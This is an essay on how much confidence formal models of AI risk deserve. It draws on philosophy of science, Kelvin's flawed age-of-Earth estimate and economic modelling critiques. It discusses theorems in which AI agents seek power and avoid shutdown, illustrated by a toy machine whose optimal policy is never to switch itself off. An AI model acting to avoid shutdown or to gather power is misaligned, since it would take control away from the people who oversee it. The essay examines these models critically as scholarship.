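# How much confidence formal models of AI risk deserve

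## What is a formal model of AI risk, and what does its proof establish?

A formal model of AI risk describes mathematically a situation in which advanced artificial intelligence could do great harm, and draws conclusions from that description by proof or calculation. Some models give grounds for fearing catastrophe. In one well-known family, an AI agent does best under most of the goals it might have by gathering power and avoiding shutdown. Others give grounds for reassurance, for instance by deriving that the gains from AI outweigh a given chance of disaster. The derivation is often beyond dispute, but whether the modelled situation resembles the one people will actually face remains open.

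Philosophers of science call the part of the world that a model stands for its *target system*. Standard examples of models in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the billiard-ball model of a gas and the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for the numbers of predators and prey. A biologist can count foxes and rabbits, but the target of an AI risk model is usually a machine that nobody has built yet, in a society that may have changed considerably by the time it is built.

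No model copies its target in full. An *abstraction* omits a feature without introducing a falsehood, as when an astronomer's model gives only the planets' positions over time. An *idealisation* is a deliberately false assumption, usually made to keep the mathematics workable, as when a physicist treats an ice rink as frictionless. Most models contain both. A model of AI risk abstracts if it omits which company built the AI, and idealises if it assumes that the AI never errs in pursuing its goal. The distinction is not always this clear, because some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, also use "abstraction" for omitting something that makes a causal difference. If the company's identity affected the danger, omitting it would no longer be harmless.

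A model's conclusions rest on *premises*, the statements from which its reasoning starts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a *valid* argument as one whose premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and a *sound* argument as a valid one whose premises are all true. For example, if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid, but its premises are false, so it gives no reason to believe its conclusion. A *theorem* is a statement that somebody has proved. Applied to the world, it is a conditional claim that anything meeting its assumptions also has a certain property. The proof doesn't establish whether anything in the world meets those assumptions.

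### A correct calculation of the wrong age

The toaster example is too easy, because nobody would accept its premises. In a harder case from Victorian physics, one of the best physicists of the time chose premises that looked good.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, set out to calculate the age of the Earth from its heat. He supposed that the planet had solidified from a molten state, equally hot throughout, and that its surface had stayed at a constant temperature ever since. Heat then leaks outwards, a cooled skin forms and thickens, and the temperature just below the surface climbs less and less steeply with depth. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this with a roast turkey in a freezer. If the temperature rises by 20 degrees per millimetre of meat after five minutes, it rises by 10 degrees per millimetre after twenty minutes and by 5 after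 eighty, because the gradient falls with the square root of the time. Anyone who finds a turkey in the freezer can therefore work out when it went in. For the Earth the formula is

$$t = \frac{T^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}$$

where $t$ is the age, $T$ is how much hotter than its surface the planet was at the start, $\kappa$ measures how readily heat spreads through rock, and $G$ is the temperature gradient near the surface today. Kelvin took a starting temperature of about 3,900 °C from melting experiments, $\kappa$ from laboratory measurements, and a gradient of about 36 °C per kilometre from readings in several parts of the world. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, he arrived at an age between 24 million and 400 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

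Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because he assumed that the Earth is rigid and uniform, so that heat can leave the deep interior only by slow conduction. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found this flaw. He instead modelled a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a churning fluid, which carries heat upwards quickly. The hot interior then keeps the temperature gradient at the surface steep for a very long time, and the measured gradients fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Kelvin's arithmetic and measurements were fine. Perry wrote in *Nature* in 1895 that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", and the same calculation with today's best values gives 24 to 96 million years.

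Perry changed a *structural assumption*, an assumption about what the model contains, what can happen in it, and in what order. The numbers that go into $T$, $\kappa$ and $G$ are *parameter values*. The distinction matters for interpreting any model's margin of error. Kelvin's range of 24 to 400 million years reflected uncertainty about the parameters but held the structure fixed, so the true age could be more than ten times its upper limit. Better temperature measurements would have narrowed the range without correcting the structural error.

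Laid out as an argument, the calculation looks like this:

1. Any rigid, uniform body that began at temperature $T$ and has cooled by conduction to a surface gradient $G$ has the age that the formula gives.
2. The Earth is such a body.
3. $T$, $\kappa$ and $G$ have the values that Kelvin took from experiment.

The statement about rigid bodies is mathematics, and it is still true. The risk was entirely in the claim that the Earth is a rigid body. Before the calculation, a geologist could doubt a figure of 100 million years for any reason, but rejecting it afterwards meant rejecting something about the Earth's structure or the measurements. In an applied argument, a proof moves doubt from the conclusion to the premises without removing it. This helps when the premises are easier to check than the conclusion was, but only a little when they are just as obscure.

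Kelvin had good evidence for his structural premise. He knew from the study of tides in the solid Earth that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle are as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock which holds its shape over short periods may still flow over a billion years. Kelvin had applied his evidence to a timescale over which nobody had tested it.

Knowing in general that the premises were open to question did not help much either. In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* (1899), the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that even the most rigorous reasoning leads astray when it "starts from limited and uncertain premises". He challenged Kelvin's "very sure assumption" that the Earth began molten, arguing that an Earth built up slowly from meteorites might never have been liquid. That was a fair challenge, but the decisive error was elsewhere. Kelvin had also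 wrongly assumed that there was no undiscovered source of energy. Radioactivity heats the Earth from within, and later writers blamed his mistake on not knowing about it. But adding radioactive heat to his calculation leaves his answer almost unchanged because, according to American Scientist, conduction could have drawn heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years, a layer with about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. Correcting a false premise may therefore overturn a conclusion or barely change it, and the way to find out is to replace the premise and redo the derivation.

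### Writing down what an agent wants

Many models of AI risk include an agent (a machine, a person or a whole society) that has a goal. Modellers usually represent the goal with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers whichever outcome or gamble has the higher expected number. A gamble's expected number is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

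The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Suppose that getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home yields an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The utilities therefore represent how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as their ranking, and a modeller who picks them makes a substantial claim about the agent. Most decision theorists today take utility simply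 as a measure of preference, so the claim need not be that the agent is selfish or seeks pleasure.

Research on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, typically uses a similar model called a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. For example, a machine might have two states, on and off, and be able to switch itself off but not back on. If "on" has a reward of 1 and "off" a reward of 0, the optimal policy is to stay on for ever. If the rewards are swapped, the optimal policy is to switch off at once. The same mathematics applies in both cases,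 and the optimal policies differ only because the reward functions do.

### Four kinds of model

Formal work on AI risk falls roughly into four kinds, which differ in what they take as given.

Theorems about agents describe what an agent of a certain mathematical type would do. The best-known example is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, meaning to keep a range of options available. These symmetries occur in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. The paper makes no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale, and it leaves the step from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn to future work.

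Decision models for a society treat AI development as a gamble by a whole population and calculate how large a risk of disaster the benefits could justify. The utility function in such a model represents human preferences, and the AI may appear only as a source of income and a probability of death.

Growth and forecasting models project AI's future capability or its effect on the economy. If capability doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold in two years; if it doubles every twelve months, it grows fourfold. The doubling time is a parameter, but the assumption that doubling continues at a steady rate is part of the model's structure, and a more exact estimate of the doubling time does not support that assumption.

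One way to estimate AI risk is to break a path to catastrophe into a series of premises, assign each a probability given that the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities. Six premises at 80 per cent each give about 26 per cent, and six at 90 per cent give about 53 per cent. The calculation omits any path to catastrophe that bypasses one of the premises, however carefully the author has chosen the percentages.

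### Why reason formally at all

A good physicist can be badly wrong about the Earth, which is a reason to want evidence as well as theory, but evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction can be dangerous to gather. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson argue that people should not test the hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. Gathering less direct evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger exists. They take no side on whether it does, and conclude that the discussion also needs theoretical tools.

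Kovarik and colleagues also give a reason to think that a crude model could be useful. In their example, Alice has built a rocket and pointed it straight at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. To assess Bob's objection, they need a model in which the Moon moves, but it doesn't have to predict the flight accurately, which might require mathematics that nobody has invented yet. The paper lists similar conditions for models of extinction by AI, and its authors suspect that a model meeting all of them might be too complex to solve.

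The argument for theory is good, but models of AI risk are harder to check against evidence than Kelvin's model was. Rocks suggested to geologists a much longer history than Kelvin allowed, and in the twentieth century radiometric dating settled the matter independently of his model. Such evidence cannot correct a prediction of human extinction in time to be useful, and it might correct a mistaken assurance of safety too late. Nearly all of the checking therefore has to focus on the premises, some of which concern matters that people can study safely, and on whether what a theorem states supports the use somebody wants to make of it.

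The philosopher David Thorstad questions that link in the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. The argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources or survival. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) holds that the argument needs a strong version of this thesis, and that neither the informal case for it nor theorems like those of Turner and colleagues establish a version strong enough. An objection of this kind can succeed even if every proof is correct. It would also leave the thesis undecided, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a flaw in one argument for a conclusion is no reason to reject the conclusion. Perry's calculation had the same limit. It showed that the Earth could be billions of years old, but other evidence was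 needed to show that it was.

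## How can a proof from false premises tell us anything about the world?

For a long time, mathematical arguments about nature began with premises considered self-evidently true, so their conclusions were considered true as well. Landsman's *Philosophy of Mathematical Physics* traces the gradual shift from this pattern, which Newton still followed, to one in which the premises are merely assumptions. Many modellers now go further and start from assumptions they know to be false. Kelvin believed that the Earth was rigid, whereas economists who model a country as having infinitely many people, and chemists who treat molecules as taking up no room, know that these assumptions are false.

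An argument from false premises may be valid, but it is unsound. Nancy Cartwright has made this objection to economic theory in particular. Yet chemists who treat molecules as points predict the pressure of many real gases rather well. Some philosophers of science argue that the false premises do no harm in such cases, and others argue that they help in some way that the definition of soundness doesn't cover.

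### Resemblance

In 1988 the philosopher Ronald Giere proposed judging models by how closely they resemble their targets in particular respects, instead of by whether they are true. A map of the London Underground shows the stations in the right order but gets the distances between them wrong, and people don't call it false. Likewise, an ideal gas closely resembles a real one in how its pressure changes with temperature, but much less closely in what its molecules are like.

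This fits the way people talk about models, but it leaves little role for proof. In *Soundness Analysis*, Panjwani and Lehtinen (2023) point out that proof is valuable because it preserves truth. But proving a theorem does not make a model any more or less similar to its target. If similarity were all that mattered, they argue, a conclusion would carry the same weight as any of the assumptions behind it, and there would be no reason to value deduction.

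Nearly correct premises can also lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Suppose a machine has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day, and an engineer models it as never failing. The model's prediction for a single day is off by only one percentage point. Over 500 days, the model still gives a 100 per cent chance of no failure, while the real chance is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent.

As a partial answer, Giere's defenders say that a proof can reveal a surprising property of a model, which others then know to look for in the target. But they have to use some other means to find out whether the target has it. Kelvin's cooling sphere resembled the Earth in its shape, hot interior and rigid outer layers, but not in its age.

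### Credible worlds

The economist Robert Sugden tries to identify those other means in *Credible Worlds* (2000), where he examines two models he admires and asks how they could tell anyone about real life.

George Akerlof's model of the used-car market has two groups of traders. The first group owns all the cars. Each owner knows the quality of her own car, measured by what it is worth to her, and the qualities are spread evenly from zero up to some maximum. Every car is worth half as much again to the second group, so every car ought to change hands. But the buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price $p$, the only owners willing to sell are those whose cars are worth $p$ or less to them, so the average quality on sale is $p/2$. To a buyer, the average car is therefore worth

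$$\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{p}{2} = \frac{3}{4}\,p$$

which is less than the price. The same problem arises at every price, and nobody buys a car. If the sellers are as ignorant as the buyers, trade goes ahead normally.

Thomas Schelling's model represents a city as a board of 64 squares. Dimes and pennies stand for the members of two groups, and some squares are empty. A coin counts as content if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The player moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, until every coin is content. The coins usually end up sharply segregated even when the rule is mild. Sugden tried this on a computer and got the same result.

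Neither Akerlof nor Schelling had proved anything about a real market or a real city. Akerlof's result holds under specific assumptions, including two kinds of trader and a valuation ratio of exactly 3 to 2. He wanted readers to accept a much broader claim, roughly that trade shrinks in any market as sellers come to know more than buyers. Sugden argues that deduction cannot get from the result to the broader claim, because a conclusion cannot be stronger than its premises. Attaching every assumption to the conclusion as a condition ("if people lived on checkerboards, and if there were only two colours, and if ...") doesn't help either, because that only restates the theorem.

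The remaining step has to be inductive, like the step from segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit to segregation in Cleveland. Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is more like Baltimore's than like Schelling's board. He thinks that people may generalise from an imaginary city if it is credible, as a realistic novel is. Its assumptions should fit together and fit what people know about causes in the real world. It also helps if the result survives changes to the assumptions, but this only supports a step from one model to other models. Mäki, a philosopher of economics, replies that Schelling's board is less of an invention than Sugden suggests. In Mäki's view, Schelling isolated a single causal connection between people's preferences and where they live by assuming away collective action, forceful zoning and large differences in income.

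A model's credibility is only weak grounds for drawing conclusions about the world. Sugden admits that he can offer only a few criteria for credibility. Kelvin's model of the Earth met them, because it was coherent and agreed with the physics of its day, but it gave the wrong age for the Earth.

Schelling also had an advantage over people who model AI catastrophe, because Americans could already see that their cities were segregated, and his model offered a cause. Sugden distinguishes this kind of reasoning, in which people have observed both the cause and the effect, from prediction, in which they have observed only the cause and infer the effect. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe are predictions, and for many of them nobody has observed the cause yet either.

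### Translating into mathematics and back

Other philosophers have studied how people get from the world to the mathematics and back. On the *mapping account*, mathematics represents a phenomenon through a mapping that preserves structure. *A Robustly Inferential Conception of the Role of Mathematics in Science* (McCullough-Benner, 2022) credits the name to Christopher Pincock. For example, the machine from the previous section can switch itself off but not back on. Being on and being off correspond to two states in a Markov decision process, and pressing the switch corresponds to an action that leads from the first state to the second. The mapping preserves structure if the mathematics has a counterpart for every route between the machine's conditions and, like the machine, has no route from off back to on.

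Bueno and Colyvan (2011), in *An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics*, turn this into a procedure with three steps. A scientist translates the relevant structure of a physical situation into mathematics (*immersion*), derives consequences within the mathematics (*inference*), and translates those consequences back into physical terms (*interpretation*). Bueno and a co-author (2019) later applied the procedure to the laws of physics.

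Only the inference step is pure mathematics. Kelvin carried it out without error but went wrong at immersion, when he modelled the Earth as a rigid sphere. People can also go wrong at interpretation. Suppose a theorem shows that a machine's optimal policy is never to switch itself off. Anyone who reports this as "the machine wants to survive" has added a desire that isn't in the mathematics, which only ranks policies by total reward.

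Nguyen and Frigg (2017), in *Mathematics is not the only language in the book of nature*, point out that the mapping account assumes the target has a structure without explaining how it comes to have one. They propose that people attribute a structure to a target by describing it in physical terms. This matters for the machine with the switch, because two engineers could disagree about whether it is on or off while it is paused, or while a copy of its program is running on another computer. Each could then build a model that faithfully matched her own description.

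McCullough-Benner prefers an account based on inferences. Physicists of Newton's time used an early, inconsistent form of calculus with great success. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so they must have accepted some inferences and rejected others. On his account, a mathematical representation consists of a physical reading of the symbols, an initial description of the target, and a set of permitted patterns of inference. These patterns must preserve truth if the representation is accurate.

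Similar care makes sense with idealisations. A physicist who treats an ice rink as frictionless can infer that a skater will hardly slow down over the first few metres, but not that she will glide for ever. It is hard to know which inferences to reject when nobody can observe the system being modelled.

### Idealisations that nobody can take out

A popular answer is that a good model tells us about the world through its true parts, while its false parts distort only what is irrelevant. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that this requires three things: the features that matter in the system being modelled must be separable from those that don't, the model's accurate parts must be separable from its inaccurate ones, and the accurate parts must line up with the features that matter. He concentrates on the model, and argues that many of the best models in science cannot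 be divided this way.

Rice's main example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of a given amount of gas. Physicists who explain the law by the motion of molecules assume that the molecules have no volume, exert no forces on one another, and move at random with statistically independent velocities. These idealisations let them use the central limit theorem, which gives the velocities a bell-shaped distribution. Rice holds that there is no real answer to what the law would look like without the idealisations, because the mathematics would no longer apply.

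Idealisations can also misdescribe something that matters. The Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics concerns two versions of a gene that occur in proportions $p$ and $q$. It predicts that the three possible pairings occur in the proportions $p^2$, $2pq$ and $q^2$ in every later generation. If the two versions make up 60 and 40 per cent, the pairings make up 36, 48 and 16 per cent. Biologists derive this for an infinitely large population that mates at random, without mutation, migration or selection. But every real population is finite, so chance alone shifts its proportions from one generation to the next, and the assumption of infinite size leaves this out.

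Rice also draws on the philosopher Robert Batterman's work on phase changes such as boiling. The theory represents boiling as a sharp break in a curve. The equations of statistical mechanics give only smooth curves for any finite number of particles, so physicists obtain the break by letting the number of particles approach infinity. The explanation therefore requires a false assumption, since a real kettle contains a finite number of molecules.

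Rice suggests that a model with false premises can be informative because it may behave like its target on a large scale, even while differing from it in almost every detail. Physicists say that systems alike in this way, such as some fluids and magnets, belong to the same *universality class*. A model gas can then show how pressure depends on temperature in a real gas, even if the dependence has different causes in the two. Rice allows that some successful models work differently and represent the relevant causes accurately.

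This is a reasonable defence of the ideal gas law, because people can measure real gases, but it is a much weaker defence of a theorem about an ideal agent. The assumption that an agent always chooses optimally may well be pervasive in Rice's sense, since it is often what lets modellers calculate the agent's behaviour. To apply the theorem to a future machine, a modeller would need evidence that the machine will behave like the ideal agent on the large scale, and the theorem does not provide any.

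### Soundness Analysis

Panjwani and Lehtinen think that people can sometimes separate the true from the false even when an idealisation concerns something important, because precise claims entail vaguer ones. An economist might assume that demand $D$ depends on price $p$ by the equation $D = 1/p$. No real market obeys that equation exactly, but it entails that demand falls as the price rises, which may well be true. An economist who measures entrepreneurial ability on a scale from 0 to 1 is also idealising, because the scale has infinitely many points, but it is still true that some people are better entrepreneurs than others.

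Their method, *Soundness Analysis*, looks for such truths inside a model and asks whether they are enough. It goes as follows:

1. Choose one conclusion that the modeller has derived.
2. Find sentences that hold in the model and are also true of the target. Reject any that are plainly false of the target. One example is "common knowledge" in game theory, which requires Alice to know that Bob knows that Alice knows, and so on without end.
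3. Try to derive the conclusion from the remaining sentences by logic alone, without using any special properties of the objects in the model.

In symbols, let $M$ be the model, $c$ the conclusion, and $T$ the set of truths about the target. The analysis succeeds if there is a set of premises $P$ such that

$$P \subset T, \qquad c \notin P, \qquad M \models P, \qquad P \vdash c$$

The first condition is that the premises are true of the target, and the second is that the conclusion is not one of the premises. The notation $M \models P$ means the premises $P$ also hold in the model $M$, and $P \vdash c$ means the conclusion $c$ follows from $P$ by rules of inference.

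Modellers more often replace false assumptions with more realistic ones, or check that a result still holds when they swap one false assumption for another. The proof usually still contains some false assumption afterwards. A successful Soundness Analysis leaves no false assumptions, so the argument is sound as well as valid.

### The rule of law in post-Soviet Russia

Panjwani and Lehtinen try their method on a model of corruption. When the Soviet Union fell, a prominent view was that private owners would press the government for the rule of law to protect their property. Privatisation did not have that effect. In 2002, the economists Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz offered an explanation: owners can strip a firm's assets instead of building the firm up, and those who do prefer a state without the rule of law.

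In their model, each owner has an asset-stripping ability $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Stripping a firm pays $f + \theta$, where $f$ is what the firm produces. Building it up pays $f + g - I$, where $g$ is the firm's growth and $I$ is the cost of investing. This cost is $I_L$ under the rule of law and a higher amount, $I_N$, without it. If the rule of law will arrive with probability $\pi$, building pays better for every owner whose ability is below the threshold

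$$\theta^* = g - \pi I_L - (1 - \pi) I_N$$

Owners above the threshold strip their firms and support the status quo. The probability $\pi$ falls as their share of all owners, $x$, rises.

Hoff and Stiglitz show that such a country can have both a lawful and a lawless equilibrium. Panjwani and Lehtinen find this plausible without a model, since it is an ordinary coordination problem. They are more interested in a less obvious result, the *social multiplier*. A change that directly increases demand for the rule of law also increases that demand indirectly.

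As an invented example, let $g = 1$, $I_L = 0.3$ and $I_N = 0.9$, with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\pi = 1 - x$. The threshold is then $0.1 + 0.6\pi$, and the model is in equilibrium when 75 per cent of owners support the status quo and the rule of law has a 25 per cent chance. Suppose foreign pressure raises that chance by 10 percentage points. The threshold rises by 0.06, so 6 per cent of owners switch sides. Their switch raises the chance by another 6 points, which leads a further 3.6 per cent to switch, and so on. Eventually 15 per cent of owners have switched, two and a half times the direct effect.

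Hoff and Stiglitz derived the multiplier with calculus, for which they assumed a continuum of owners and smooth functions. Panjwani and Lehtinen keep only three claims:

- The larger the group that favours the status quo, the lower the probability of the rule of law.
- The higher that probability, the better at asset-stripping an owner must be to favour the status quo.
- The better at it an owner must be, the smaller the group that favours the status quo.

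The multiplier follows from these. Suppose that something raises the probability of the rule of law. The group favouring the status quo then shrinks to the abler asset-strippers, which is the direct effect. This raises the probability further, so still more owners change sides, which is the indirect effect. The argument doesn't require infinitely many owners, or even numerical probabilities. Panjwani and Lehtinen suggest that "low", "medium" and "high" could be enough.

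This more general argument is less precise. The three claims establish only the direction of the effect, while the factor of two and a half came from the invented numbers. The claims are also stronger than they look, since each implies that even the smallest increase has an effect. If the probability can only be low, medium or high, a few owners could change sides without raising it from medium to high, and the feedback would stop there. If the claims are weakened to allow for this, they show only that the indirect effect never works against the direct one.

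Panjwani and Lehtinen leave open whether the claims were true of Russia. But they have replaced a general worry about unrealistic models with questions a historian could investigate, such as whether a larger status quo camp made reform less likely.

Panjwani and Lehtinen also admit that their analysis cannot rule out that a modeller has omitted something relevant, so its conclusions hold only other things being equal. For example, if the asset-strippers responded to the threat of reform by bribing more officials, the multiplier would still operate, but the rule of law might become less likely overall. This qualification is broad enough that they see no obstacle in principle to applying their analysis to the Hardy–Weinberg law, although biologists commonly regard its conclusion as false of real populations.

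Rice's objection therefore survives in part. The Russian example shows that an idealised cause can yield a true premise, but it doesn't explain the boiling kettle. Panjwani and Lehtinen expect many results to fail their test because those results depend on false assumptions. They also hold that anyone who believes a conclusion because of an idealised model is assuming that a Soundness Analysis of it would succeed.

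### Questions to ask about a theorem

These accounts suggest several questions to ask when applying a theorem to the world. The machine with the switch is a convenient case to try them on. If it receives a reward of 1 for being on and 0 for being off, its optimal policy is to stay on for ever.

1. What does each term stand for in the world? "Off" could mean a pause, a loss of power or the deletion of every copy of the program, and the theorem may fit only some of these.
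2. Which assumptions are false, and does the proof need them? The rewards of 1 and 0 are arbitrary, but any numbers would do as long as being on has the higher one. The proof does need the machine to choose the optimal action every time.
3. How much of the conclusion follows from what is true? Suppose that the machine follows its optimal policy 99 days in 100 and switches itself off by mistake on the other. The assumption of optimal choice is then nearly right, but the machine will more likely than not have switched itself off for good within 69 days.
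4. If nobody can remove the false assumptions, what evidence is there, apart from the proof, that the model and the target behave alike? For a gas, it comes from measurements. For a machine, it would have to come from watching similar machines, in conditions similar enough to those that matter.
5. What has the modeller left out that could cancel the effect? In this case it is anyone who can pull out the plug.

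## When does mathematics lend a conclusion more authority than it has earned?

Rewriting an argument about the world as equations adds no evidence for it, but often makes it more persuasive. The mathematician Jacob Schwartz complained of this in *The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science*, a 1962 essay that appears in Hersh's *18 Unconventional Essays on the Nature of Mathematics* (2006). People can derive theorems from a foolish idea as easily as from a brilliant one, and in Schwartz's words "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad". Later critics, most of them writing about economics, have described more specific ways this happens. Their complaints are relevant to AI risk because people who model it often use economists' tools, including ideal agents, utility functions and growth curves.

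### Assumptions taken literally

The Schrödinger equation for the hydrogen atom takes a mathematician considerable effort to solve, but it is only an approximation that leaves out the electron's spin and magnetic and relativistic effects. A physicist knows this and pays little attention to the equation's finer technical details. A mathematician needs fixed premises, and so turns the physicist's convenient simplifications into axioms. Schwartz feared that physicists would then take the axioms literally too, and stop asking what happens if they are relaxed. An argument that convinces only when it is exact may fail if its assumptions change slightly, while a rougher argument may survive.

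Taking definitions too literally can also lead people to reject good ideas. In the 1920s physicists began calculating with the Dirac delta function, a spike with no width and infinite height that encloses an area of 1. No ordinary function has these properties, so mathematicians treated it as an amusing example of physicists' naivety until they found a broader definition of a function that made sense of it.

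Schwartz's most careful example is a difficult theorem that distracted people from the assumption their explanation depended on. Physicists want to explain why the air in a room has nearly the same pressure everywhere, although its molecules could in principle all gather in one corner. Many turned to a theorem of George Birkhoff's. Under a certain condition, it implies that the long-run average of a quantity such as pressure tends to the same constant from almost every starting arrangement of the molecules. Here "almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the mathematical space of all arrangements. To apply the theorem to a real room, a physicist must assume that arrangements with zero volume also have zero probability. But this assumption already implies that a set of arrangements with a small enough volume has a very small probability. Arrangements with noticeably uneven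 pressure occupy a tiny volume, so the assumption explains the even pressure without Birkhoff's theorem. Any theorem about "most" cases likewise needs an assumption about how probable those cases are before "most" can be read as "probably". The power-seeking theorems, which concern most reward functions, are an example.

In *The vanity of rigour in economics*, Nancy Cartwright (2009) worries that the assumptions that make a result certain within a model can also limit where it applies. She considers it unfair to criticise economists merely for making unrealistic assumptions, because a model can work like a Galilean experiment, which removes disturbances such as friction to find out what one cause does by itself. But a modeller usually has to add further assumptions before anything exact follows, and these may hold in very few places.

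George Akerlof, for example, wanted to isolate the effect of buyers' ignorance in the used-car market, but his result that nobody buys a car also depends on assuming that the cars' values start at zero. Suppose instead that the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $1,000 and $10,000, and that each car is still worth 50% more to buyers. At a price of $3,000, the cars on sale are worth an average of $2,000 to their owners and $3,000 to buyers. Cars worth up to $3,000 to their owners can therefore be sold, while the better ones stay with their owners. Buyers' ignorance still restricts trade, but the market collapsed completely because of the assumption that values start at zero.

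In *The Limits of Exact Science, from Economics to Physics*, Cartwright finds a similar limit in subjects as different as unemployment and superconductivity, with exact results holding only where people can make their models fit. In *How the laws of physics still lie*, an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, she said many people hope for a "mechanical transfer of warrants", in which whatever justifies a theory automatically justifies its applications. She considers this a narrow ideal because it would leave no room for judgement about where a theory applies.

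### From symbols to words

A paper's prose may claim more than its equations support. The economist Paul Romer calls this "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*. He argues that in good theory, the words correspond closely to the symbols, and the symbols to things people can observe. In Robert Solow's growth model, for example, "capital" refers to a variable that economists can match to national accounts, machines and buildings. Romer contrasts this with a model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, who add an input called "location" that has no unit of measurement. They assume a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether another 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as another five-year-old, a question not covered by their equations.

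His most technical example depends on the order in which two theorists took limits. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll proved that growth settles at a steady positive rate, given an assumption about knowledge that is hard to justify. They then offered a more plausible alternative, in which new knowledge arrives extremely rarely, and called the two "observationally equivalent". In a simplified version, let growth $g$ be zero until year $1/\beta$ and 2 per cent afterwards, where $\beta$ is the rate at which new knowledge arrives. Growth reaches 2 per cent eventually, however small $\beta$ is. But in year 100 it is still zero if $\beta$ is below 0.01. The two orders of calculation therefore disagree:

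$$\lim_{\beta \to 0}\Bigl(\lim_{t \to \infty} g\Bigr) = 2\%, \qquad \lim_{t \to \infty}\Bigl(\lim_{\beta \to 0} g\Bigr) = 0$$

Anyone who observes an economy does so on a particular date, and if $\beta$ is small enough they will see no growth. The mathematics of each limit is correct, but it does not support the phrase "observationally equivalent". The word "power" in the power-seeking theorems needs similar care, because there it means keeping options available, not ruling over anybody.

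Romer also gives a reason not to assume that somebody has checked the proof. One of Lucas's proofs required a fraction to be less than 1, although an equation on the same page implied that it was greater than 1. Romer regards this as an ordinary slip, but colleagues, reviewers and editors had all missed it before publication. He fears that economic theory could end up like Akerlof's car market, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. If readers cannot tell careful theory from mathiness, they will stop checking, and authors will have less reason to be careful.

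Sometimes a paper is careful but people misuse it. In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) gives that name to models whose assumptions have "dubious connections to the real world" but whose conclusions people apply to it too uncritically. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes his account of how they arise. Somebody builds a "bookshelf model" with realistic-sounding terms and assumptions not quite strange enough for readers to dismiss. People then cite the conclusion without its conditions.

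Suppose an economist assumes that developers can always switch off a faulty AI system at no cost, and derives that safety rules would do more harm than good. She cites this result when she tells a parliamentary committee to reject a safety law. When a member questions the assumption, she answers that the model is only theoretical and that every model simplifies. That defence would be fair if the model were only a theoretical exercise, but she used it to give advice. Someone who derives a catastrophe by assuming an AI that never makes mistakes can give the same defence.

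People who defend such models often appeal to Milton Friedman's view that one should judge a model by its predictions, not its assumptions. The mathbabe blog post *Chameleon models* (2014) answers that the assumptions matter more as the stakes rise. Pfleiderer wants people to put models through a "reality filter" before taking them seriously. His critics, in *Chameleon models in economics*, would rather test models rigorously wherever possible than reject them in advance. Their advice is reasonable for macroeconomists, who have decades of data, but it helps little with models of human extinction.

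### Exact answers from arbitrary inputs

Economists estimate the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide with integrated assessment models, which link emissions to temperature and temperature to lost output. William Nordhaus put the harm at about $20 or less, and Nicholas Stern put it at more than $200. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, attributes the gap to their different assumptions. Swapping those assumptions would have given Nordhaus a much higher estimate and Stern a low one.

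One of those inputs is the discount rate, which determines how much a future loss counts today. In the simplest case it is

$$R = \delta + \eta g$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the modeller discounts future wellbeing merely for being in the future, $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption. Stern set $\delta$ close to 0 and $\eta$ to 1, on ethical grounds. Nordhaus set them to 1.5 per cent and 2, to match market data. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, their discount rates are about 2 and 5.5 per cent. A loss of $1,000 a century from now then counts as about $138 today on Stern's values, and less than $5 on Nordhaus's.

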